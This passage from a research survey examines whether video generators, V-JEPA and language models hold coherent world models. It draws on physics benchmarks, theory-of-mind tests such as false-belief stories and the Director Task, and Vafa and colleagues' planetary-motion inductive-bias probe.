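Simulated scenes may differ too much from the real footage a generator trained on, so Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 real experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Filming each one twice from three angles gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a description that doesn't reveal the outcome. It then produces the next five seconds.

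The benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares the generated and real videos with four metrics. The simplest marks every place where something moved at any time and measures how far the two sets of places, $M_{\text{real}}$ and $M_{\text{gen}}$, overlap:

$$\text{Spatial IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

Two other metrics also measure when the motion occurs or how much of it there is, and the fourth compares pixels directly. Two real takes of the same experiment have an average spatial overlap of only 0.678. The researchers scaled the combined score so that a second real take would get 100.

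In January 2025, the best of eight systems, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated video out of a pair, it identified Sora's only 55.6 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Realism and physics scores had no significant correlation across the eight systems, but with so few systems, only a very strong correlation would have been significant. The individual examples are more persuasive. When Runway Gen 3 had to show a burning match going into a glass of water, it produced a video in which a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it.

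Those scores are now out of date. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) report the most recent ones in *Physics-IQ Verified*, and they also checked the benchmark itself. They found unclear descriptions for 69 of the 198 test videos and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. They corrected both problems, wrote prompts in the style each generator's makers recommend, and changed the scoring formula so that every video counts equally.

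| Generator | Original benchmark | Corrected benchmark and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

All six systems worked from a single frame. The best single-frame score in the original study was 22.8, so 35.4 under the same rules is real progress, though still far from 100. The corrections also reordered the systems considerably. Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third, partly because it had gained the most from the irrelevant movements.

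Sora 2's scores are the oddest. On the corrected benchmark, better prompts alone raised its score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. But an October 2025 run with the old prompts had scored 40.6 on the same scale, higher than any system in the table. By December the score was 16.0. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but did not explain it. Sora 2 is very unlikely to have lost most of its knowledge of physics in two months, so a low score on this benchmark can't by itself show that a generator lacks a model of the scene.

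### Surprise at impossible events

A system that doesn't have to generate images avoids some of these problems. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) studied V-JEPA, a network from Meta that predicts abstract representations of hidden parts of videos. Because it doesn't predict their pixels, it can ignore details such as the exact flicker of leaves.

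Psychologists test infants by showing them possible and impossible events and timing how long they look. Garrido and colleagues adapted this method. V-JEPA watches part of a video and predicts its representation $\hat{z}_t$ of what comes next. The actual frames then yield a representation $z_t$, and the distance between the two serves as a measure of surprise:

$$s_t = d(\hat{z}_t, z_t)$$

The test uses pairs of nearly identical videos. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and in the other it never comes out. V-JEPA passes if its prediction error is higher for the second video, which is physically impossible.

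V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98 per cent of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. Guessing gives 50 per cent. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, but they had to say in words which video was impossible, so the comparison with them is less direct. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance.

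Scores differed widely between concepts, which the averages do not show. In a separate analysis of a smaller V-JEPA, the networks scored 98.1 per cent on whether objects need support, but did no better than untrained networks on collisions. On gravity, they scored 74.9 per cent on GRASP's videos, against 55.3 for untrained networks, but showed no significant gain over untrained networks on InfLevel's. This result bears most directly on coherence, because a system that applied one principle of gravity everywhere should have improved on both. Garrido and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA's low frame rate limits it, and note that the InfLevel videos require it to take account of an earlier event that sets up the scene. If that requirement explains the result, V-JEPA could have the principle but lack the memory to apply it.

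Aw, Kotar and colleagues went further in getting several abilities out of one predictor in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (April 2026). They trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The network is given one frame and a tenth of the patches of another frame, from less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The few visible patches contain little information about what things look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the first frame and use the patches to work out how they moved.

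The researchers then probe the network by changing its input slightly. To find the outline of a cup, they move one small patch of it and have the network predict the second frame. Whatever moves along with the patch belongs to the cup. The same predictor also estimates how points move across a scene and, from two images taken side by side, relative depth, which it got right more than 90 per cent of the time. None of this requires further training. One learned predictor that handles several tasks is close to what an integrated model should look like, at least for vision over very short times.

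For physics, Aw and colleagues filmed a hand interacting with one or two objects, for instance pulling the lower one out from under the upper one. The network scored close to 100 per cent in almost every category. But the criterion was lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true second frame than the unchanged first frame was. The network also received the hand's new position. The test left out differences in mass and objects that disappear from view, which require memory. An off-the-shelf successor to V-JEPA did about as well, but a version of it trained on the children's videos did not.

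### Performance limits and training coverage

Most of the failures in these studies could also come from a system that has a sound model but can't express it, just as people who know that water splashes may be unable to draw a splash. The successes could come from a system without a general model, if it has seen enough similar cases to continue a familiar scene.

Performance limits clearly matter for video generators, as Sora 2's unstable scores show, but they explain the Manhattan result much less well. A legal turn after a detour is as easy to write as any other, and the test with corrupted routes showed that occasional errors in following an accurate map would not produce the map the researchers found. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on how economists should use these systems, concludes more generally from such evidence that researchers cannot assume a language model's errors are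 just noise around an accurate world model.

The harder problem is that the training data may already cover the test cases. The random-walk network trained on 4.7 billion tokens from a city with 9,846 streets, so each street appeared several hundred thousand times on average. The network's resistance to detours may show that it built a better map, or only that its training included nearly every situation a detour could lead to. A text prompt can also supply the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the prompt described it falling.

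Experimenters who control the training data can account for its coverage by testing a system outside its range, as Kang and colleagues did. The training data of commercial systems are secret and enormous, so it's usually impossible to know what lies outside them. Comparing a system's answers with one another partly avoids this problem, because two incompatible answers about the same corner or force can't both come from one consistent record, whatever the system was trained on.

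Another approach is to ask a language model to write its world model as a program, so that it doesn't have to carry out every step itself. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested five models this way. For open-ended situations, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced 27 valid programs out of 27, while the other three each produced 16 or 17. Validity was a poor guide to content, however. Of 134 valid programs for games, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version, and the most common fault was extra structure.

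A mismatch of this kind isn't necessarily a mistake, since many situations allow several reasonable descriptions. The study suggests this is the likely reason when all five models disagreed about a game. In the open-ended situations, 10 of 11 programs by Claude models included random events, compared with 1 of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of those programs could be coherent, and comparing it with the reference wouldn't show whether the model that wrote it would give answers consistent with the program.

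## Evidence on models of other minds and social situations

Theory of mind is the ability to track what other agents believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it with false-belief tasks, such as the story of Mara's keys. In the classic version, Sally hides a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box without Sally knowing. To pass, a child has to set aside her own knowledge of where the marble is and say that Sally will look in the basket. In another version, a crayon box contains sweets, and the child has to say what someone who hasn't opened it will expect to find.

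### Small changes to a familiar story

In 2023, Kosinski gave written versions of both tasks to language models and concluded that the best ones did about as well as nine-year-old children. In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent. When the sentence described what she saw on opening the bag, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 per cent.

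Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed theory-of-mind stories so that the familiar answer became wrong. In the stories about a cat, John leaves the cat in one container and Mark moves it to another while John is out. GPT-3.5 mostly kept giving the familiar answer.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
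| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
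| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

A second question about the transparent bag gives better evidence about coherence. When GPT-3.5 had to continue "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", it was more likely to answer "popcorn" (58 per cent) than "chocolate" (36 per cent). Together, the model's answers imply that Sam believed the bag held chocolate but was delighted to find it because she loved popcorn. An accidental double space in the prompt changed the second answer to "chocolate".

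Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. This argument assumes that the altered stories are easy for anyone with a theory of mind, but they turned out to be harder than they look. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. Models and people both got nearly everything right on standard false-belief stories, including newly written ones. The GPT models failed on Ullman's alterations, as before, but a group of 757 people also failed on half of them.

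Strachan and colleagues also point out that a model may answer wrongly about a transparent container either because it is following the familiar script or because it ignored the transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step to separate such explanations. Their results suggest that models often fail because they don't infer that somebody who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A modular system needs this inference to connect its physical part to its belief part.

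*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the inference is hard for a language model because it has never seen a transparent bag. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ullman stated in the story that "you can see what is inside".

Newer models do much better on the short stories. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) finds that frontier models now often pass them but remain below human performance on harder tests with more events and characters. When its diagnostic tool, PDDL-MIND, parses the story and records the events for the model, scores rise substantially. Many of the remaining errors therefore seem to come from losing track of events rather than from reasoning about beliefs.

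*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can identify when a person should change her mind. In one story, a barista called Noor believes she is using oat milk. If the foam tastes of almond, she has good reason to change her mind, but a carton of almond milk nearby is not enough. The 2,415 test items describe such cues in writing, across the five familiar senses and the sense of body position.

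| Tested | Should the belief change? | What is the belief now? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 67.4% | 75.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| Three people | 94.3% | 93.8% |

The models often treated a striking but inconclusive cue as sufficient, as if Noor had to believe whatever the nearest carton suggested. The test includes both kinds of answer, so a model can't do well by always assuming ignorance. However, the human baseline comes from only three computer science students, and the study didn't include any Claude, GPT-5 or GPT-6 models.

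### Separate records of fact and belief

To answer false-belief questions properly, a model needs to represent both what is true and what the character thinks is true. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for both in Mistral-7B. In their version of the barista story, a co-worker swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The model then reads a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They trained one set of probes to predict from the model's activations whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

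Many attention heads contained information about the truth of the statement. Most contained none about Noor's belief, but probes on a small group in the middle layers identified her belief more than 80 per cent of the time. Noor believes the true statement if she saw the swap and the false one if she didn't. No weighted sum of "the statement is true" and "Noor saw the swap" gives the right answer in all four cases, a problem that also arose with black and white discs in Othello. Some part of the model must therefore have combined the two facts before the probe read the result.

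Zhu and colleagues then shifted these heads' activations in the direction that represented "Noor believes this, but it is false". The table shows how this affected answers to questions about what a character believes.

| Model | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
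| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering in random directions changed little. In Mistral, steering nearly doubled the share of stories in which the model got both versions right, so the direction must affect how it handles beliefs. In DeepSeek, steering hardly changed that share. It made the model more likely to treat characters as unaware, which helped in one version and hurt in the other.

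In Mistral, the direction from the belief questions also improved performance on two other tasks. For characters who had missed the change, accuracy rose from 30 to 40 per cent on predicting their actions, and from 22 to 38 per cent on inferring their beliefs from their actions. The model therefore seems to use partly the same representation for all three tasks, which is modest evidence of integration within the social domain. The experiment does not test integration with physics, because the stories state outright whether Noor sees the swap.

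Later work has found similar representations in other settings. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) probed LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video input, on scenes from a simple grid world and found that many attention heads captured the protagonist's belief. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) looked for representations of a speaker's intention rather than a character's belief. It used prompts with closely matched wording and tested the probes on phrasings absent from their training data, so that the probes couldn't succeed just by recognising words. It concluded that models represent a speaker's intention more reliably than they act on it.

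### Knowing, predicting and keeping track

Behavioural tests show a similar gap between identifying a belief and using it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after she pays, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would get about 50 per cent right.

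| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It gave the same answer when it reasoned step by step, because its reasoning started from the snake and left out whether the neighbour knew about it.

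These results look like the fragmented system's mistake about Mara, but two features of the test make them hard to interpret. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model could score 100 per cent on the first question by always answering "no". The first column therefore doesn't show that a model worked out Mary's ignorance from the opaque can. Scores far below 50 per cent on the third question can't come from guessing, but that question is ambiguous. A model might get those scores by judging whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea, rather than by confusing what Mary knows with what the reader knows.

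When Gu and colleagues included the first question and the model's own answer in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores rose to 96.9 per cent for behaviour and 84.1 per cent for judgment. So the model could use the information when the prompt included it. GPT-4o also improved, but its judgment score reached only 42.2 per cent.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried several remedies on three smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2 per cent. A solved example raised it to 66.0 per cent but lowered the model's judgment score from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent, so a remedy for one use of a belief can harm another. Scores also depend on the test procedure,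 since Gu and colleagues had measured a judgment score of 54.6 per cent for the same model.

Saxena and colleagues tested whether models can also track mental states as they change. They used DynToM, a benchmark of connected scenes with seven or eight answer options per question, so guessing would score about 13 per cent. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 35.7 per cent, Llama-3.1-8B 19.7 and GPT-oss-20B 13.0. The best remedies raised these scores to 39.9, 32.6 and 14.4 per cent. Qwen did better on questions about how mental states changed between scenes than on questions about what those states were, so the abilities don't always build on one another in the expected order.

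Conversations are harder to track because people come and go. If Mara leaves a discussion for five minutes, a model has to remember for the rest of the conversation what she missed. The FANToM benchmark tests this with written dialogues. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) relied on published results for slightly older reasoning models because running theory-of-mind benchmarks on the newest ones, as originally planned, was too expensive. There is therefore less evidence about how the strongest systems handle conversations than about how they handle short stories.

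### When a physical fact determines what someone knows

The most direct behavioural tests of integration make a person's knowledge depend on sight lines, opacity or sound, but few such tests exist. Most social benchmarks either state what each character perceives or use a simple rule. For ToMi, a widely used set of false-belief stories, *Social World Models* (2025) tells the model to assume that characters perceive everything in their own location, and *PICTURE* (2026) includes the same assumption in a prompt. Under this rule, Mara would know where her keys were as soon as she entered the room, even if the box were steel.

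The Director Task depends on line of sight. A director and a participant face each other across a set of objects, some of which the director can't see. If the director asks for "the small candle" and the smallest candle is hidden from her, the participant should pick the smallest one that both can see. Adults still sometimes reach for the hidden candle.

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that take images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a version of the director task with coloured blocks. The models correctly identified which blocks the director could see 71.3 per cent of the time, but moved the right block only 12.0 per cent of the time. When asked to move a block, seven models got all 12 scenes wrong, while Gemini 3.0 Pro got all 12 right. The gap between the two average scores was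 59 percentage points. In earlier studies, the gap was about 44 points for adults and between 59 and 72 for children and teenagers.

In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) question the natural inference that the models know what the director sees but fail to use it, although three of them had worked on the earlier study. In their scenes of numbered blocks, a partition hides the largest block from the director, who says "move the largest block". They gave each model two prompts, identical except that one first asked which blocks the director could see.

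Without this question, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7 per cent of replies. Adding it raised the share by 12 to 88 percentage points across the six models, even though they mostly answered the question correctly. In the earlier study, the same kind of question helped, raising the share of correct moves from 12.0 to 59.3 per cent. A test that always asks both questions together can't distinguish a model's ability from the effect of the added question.

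Guo and colleagues think the first question changes how models interpret the request. After answering a question about the director's view, a model may take the next question to be about its own view. The reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the few models that show it, supports this explanation. In 318 of the 334 cases where it chose the hidden block after the first question, its reasoning stated or implied that the director couldn't see that block. When the researchers changed "Which number will you move?" to "Which number does the director want you to move?", the six GPT models chose the hidden block far less often.

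The researchers also added a sentence to the prompt stating that the director doesn't know about blocks she can't see and therefore refers only to those she can. With this addition, fewer than 1 per cent of replies correctly reported her view but still chose the hidden block. Without it, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, had chosen the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies.

These results weaken the claim that recent models can't connect a sight line to a social judgment, but they don't fully establish that the models can. The added sentence tells the model how what a person sees affects what they know, which an integrated model should work out for itself. Even with that sentence, the six GPT models chose the intended block in 53 to 96 per cent of replies. In most of the other replies, they chose visible blocks with the largest number painted on them, which is a different reading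 of "largest".

*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) distinguishes judging whether a person can see an object from judging how things look from her position, such as whether a cup is on her left. People find the second harder because they have to rotate the scene mentally. *Beyond Recognition* (2025) includes both kinds of question about the same images, so researchers can tell whether a model failed to find the objects or failed to take the other viewpoint.

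*Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) places two agents in a room where one or both can't see the other. In one example, neither agent can see the other, and a model working directly from the images gives the wrong direction. A procedure that first works out what the agent can perceive uses sound to find the right direction. A few chosen examples can't show how reliable this procedure is, but they illustrate a useful way to test whether a model still uses information from one sense when another is blocked.

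### Norms and common ground

Common ground is what people in a conversation mutually take for granted about the world and each other. The Director Task partly tests common ground, because the human version makes clear that only objects both people can see are part of the game. The sentence Guo and colleagues added gave the models a similar rule.

Strachan and colleagues tested understanding of social norms with stories about faux pas, remarks that a speaker would not have made if she had known the full situation. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. To understand the story, a reader has to recognise that the remark is hurtful and that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new.

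GPT-4 recognised the insult but scored well below people on the question of whether Lisa knew. It usually answered that the story didn't include this information, which is literally true. When the researchers asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly. LLaMA2-70B had outscored the human participants on the original test, where the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. Further tests suggested that it scored well because it was inclined to assume ignorance.

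Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's social abilities match across tasks by giving the same nine models stills from short animations in which triangles appear to coax or mock each other. The models' descriptions averaged 2.31 on a 0-to-5 scale of how much intention they attributed to the triangles, compared with 4.3 for typical adults. No model was closest to typical adults on both this task and the Director Task. This is consistent with a fragmented social model, but the evidence is weak. The models saw 16 still frames instead of a moving film, other language models scored their descriptions, and people can also be strong in one social ability and weak in another.

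### Why social answers are harder to score

Correct answers can be harder to establish for social questions than for physical ones. A camera can record where a ball lands, but the story doesn't specify what Lisa knew about the curtains, so the scoring guide relies on what most readers would assume. Whether her remark was rude also depends on the friendship and local custom, since some friends expect blunt opinions. Even in the Director Task, the "correct" answer is debatable because people can refer to things they can't currently see.

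Researchers deal with this by keeping only the cases on which people agree. Gu and colleagues kept only the 1,147 of 3,600 stories that all three annotators accepted in every respect. Chan and colleagues gave annotators feedback on the first 100 items to make their judgments more consistent. Agreement on whether a belief should change then reached 0.74 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Filtering makes the scores more trustworthy but removes many of the ambiguous situations that make social life difficult.

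Comparing a model's answers with one another makes a test less dependent on an outside standard. If one answer is that Mary doesn't know about the mould and another is that she will report it to the cashier, the two conflict in any culture, unless she discovers the mould on the way. But Guo and colleagues found that the order of questions can change the answers, so a fair test would ask each question in a separate conversation as well as asking them together.

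## Training experiments on planetary motion

Researchers can know exactly what a network has seen if they generate its training data from a known law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Vafa had also led the study of Manhattan's streets.

Their experiment takes its question from the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This geometry predicts where a planet will be but doesn't explain why it moves that way. Isaac Newton explained it with a force between any two bodies that depends on their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between them:

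$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa (2025) noted in a thread about the paper that Newton's laws add little for someone who cares only about orbits. But the laws also apply to pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. Vafa uses this example to distinguish a world model, which is useful for many tasks, from a prediction, which is useful for one.

### A network that predicts orbits

The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They recorded the positions of the sun and planets every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each spanning about 1.4 per cent of the distance from the Earth to the sun. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position from all the earlier ones. Its input contained no masses, velocities or forces.

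On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, its squared error after 100 steps was still about a thousand times lower than that of a baseline that always predicted the planet's last observed position.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out whether the network had learned more than orbits, Vafa and colleagues looked at how it generalised from a few examples of something new. They call their method an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read anything from a network's activations, as the probes in earlier experiments do. It has four steps:

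1. The researcher chooses a world model to test for, in the form of a function $\phi$ that gives the state $\phi(x)$ behind every input $x$.
2. She makes a small dataset $D$ in which the labels depend only on the state. In the simplest case, she assigns each state a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. She fine-tunes the network on $D$, which means training it a little further, and records the predictions $\hat{m}_D(x)$ that it now makes for other inputs.
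4. She repeats this with many datasets, 100 in these experiments, starting from the original network each time, and compares the predictions.

No single prediction is right or wrong, because a few examples leave the other labels open. But a network that generalises by state should always give the same label to two inputs with the same state. This is the inductive bias towards respecting state, or R-IB:

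$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \,\big|\, \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$

It should also often give different labels to inputs with different states. This is the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, or D-IB:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \,\big|\, \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

Both scores are necessary, since a network that gave every input the same label would respect state perfectly and distinguish nothing.

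Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a short line and moves left or right. The table shows how two invented networks might label three sequences of moves after fine-tuning on four different datasets. One network generalises by the counter's position, and the other by its last move.

| Moves | Position | Labels from the network that uses position | Labels from the network that uses the last move |
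|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Right, right, left | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Right, right | 3 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The network that uses position always gives the top two sequences the same label, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5, the most one can expect, because two positions receive the same random label half the time. The other network has an R-IB of 0.5 and a D-IB of 0.25. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On that scale, the network that uses position scores 1 on both measures, and the other scores 0 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB.

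A planet's state is a set of continuous numbers: its position and velocity relative to the sun, and the two masses. Two orbits almost never have exactly the same state, so for planets the team measured how close the predictions were:

$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat{m}_D(x_i) - \hat{m}_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

The researchers compared the network's results with those of an "oracle", a simple learner given the true state. If the network generalised by Newtonian state, it would make similar predictions for two orbits whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

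### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. The predictions were poor. The forces had been scaled so that the strongest in each orbit was 1. This cancels out the masses, so the right answer depended only on the planet's position relative to the sun. The network could not learn this rule even though its input included the planet's position.

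In a larger test, the team fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in thousands of systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples (which they call "galaxies") of its predictions.

| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
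| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. When the team gave the oracle the same examples, the search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which probably takes the result too literally. The five samples were random selections of 1,000 predictions by the same fine-tuned network on the same test set, so they should all reflect the same underlying function. The search most likely returned a different formula each time because no short formula fits well, so it fit the noise in each sample. The result is good evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law of force,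 but much weaker evidence that it learned five laws, or any separate laws at all.

Another possible objection is that the task was unfair. A planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit, so nobody could work out its mass from positions alone. The team partly addressed this by including two known forces from every test system in the training examples. They also trained a new network on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. The formula that best fit its predictions, $m_1/e^r$, still did not match Newton's law.

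Newton's law appears many times in the text used to train language models, so the team also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and had to fill in the remaining force values. The team told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the values were forces.

In the team's sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) at step 2, and the value is about $2.91 \times 10^{-5}$. Multiplying this value by the squared distance from the sun, about 728, gives 0.0212. The known value at step 5 gives the same product. A solver who noticed this could find the value at any other step by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at that step. For step 449, the result is about $3.23 \times 10^{-5}$.

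The models mostly didn't find this rule. Symbolic regression on the answers of o3 and Gemini produced formulas in which force depended on one mass and not on distance. The test covered only five solar systems, and writing out 450 numbers is tedious as well as difficult, so it is weak evidence about what the models could do with a calculator. All three models are also more than a year old.

Newer tests let a model run its own experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) places language-model agents in simulated worlds with altered laws and asks them to write the law as a program. In one published run, the agent recognised a variation on a familiar law, in which force is inversely proportional to distance rather than to its square, and correctly attributed this to the world having two dimensions. But it missed a steady northward push on every body, which no textbook would have suggested, and received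 4 points out of 10 for its explanation.

### Lines and boards

Vafa and colleagues applied the same probe to two simpler worlds, Othello and a lattice, their name for a line of two to five positions like the one in the example above. They tested five kinds of network, including transformers, RNNs, LSTMs and Mamba. RNNs and LSTMs are older recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary. Mamba is a newer design that also keeps one. After training, each network's top choice of next move was legal every time on the five-position line and more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello.

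On the line, the networks' inductive bias towards the true position was strong when there were few positions and weakened as the number grew. The transformer consistently did worst. With five positions, it scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for the LSTM. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the overall pattern as success on the simplest systems that fades quickly as they become more complex. But a line with five positions is still very simple, so the transformer's low scores there are more surprising than its failure with gravity.

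The team also tested whether the Othello networks could learn new tasks that depend on the board. One task was to judge whether black or white has more discs. The table shows each network's probe scores and its accuracy on this task with and without earlier training on the game.

| Network | Respects the board | Distinguishes boards | Accuracy without earlier training | Accuracy with earlier training |
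|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.73 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with a better inductive bias learn the new tasks better, but they give the correlation without its sign. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation with accuracy is negative, between about −0.6 and −0.7 on the three tasks they tried. The RNN has the best combined probe score and the lowest accuracy on all three. A correlation over only five networks means little, whether positive or negative, but these data don't support the claim that the probe predicts how well a network adapts.

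A low probe score may partly reflect how a network learns arbitrary labels from little data, as well as whether it represents the board. Learning Othello raised the transformer's accuracy on the disc-counting task by 20 percentage points, so it must have learned something useful about the board. Yet its probe scores were no better than those of a transformer with no earlier training, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. The scores also depend on how many examples the networks see during fine-tuning. With 10 examples, the trained transformer scored 0.86 for respecting the board and 0.36 for distinguishing boards. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85.

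These results don't contradict the earlier editing experiments, which showed that Othello-GPT uses its board representation to choose moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network relies on the board when it learns another task, and a network could use the board to choose moves without relying on it for that learning.

### Enough of the board to move

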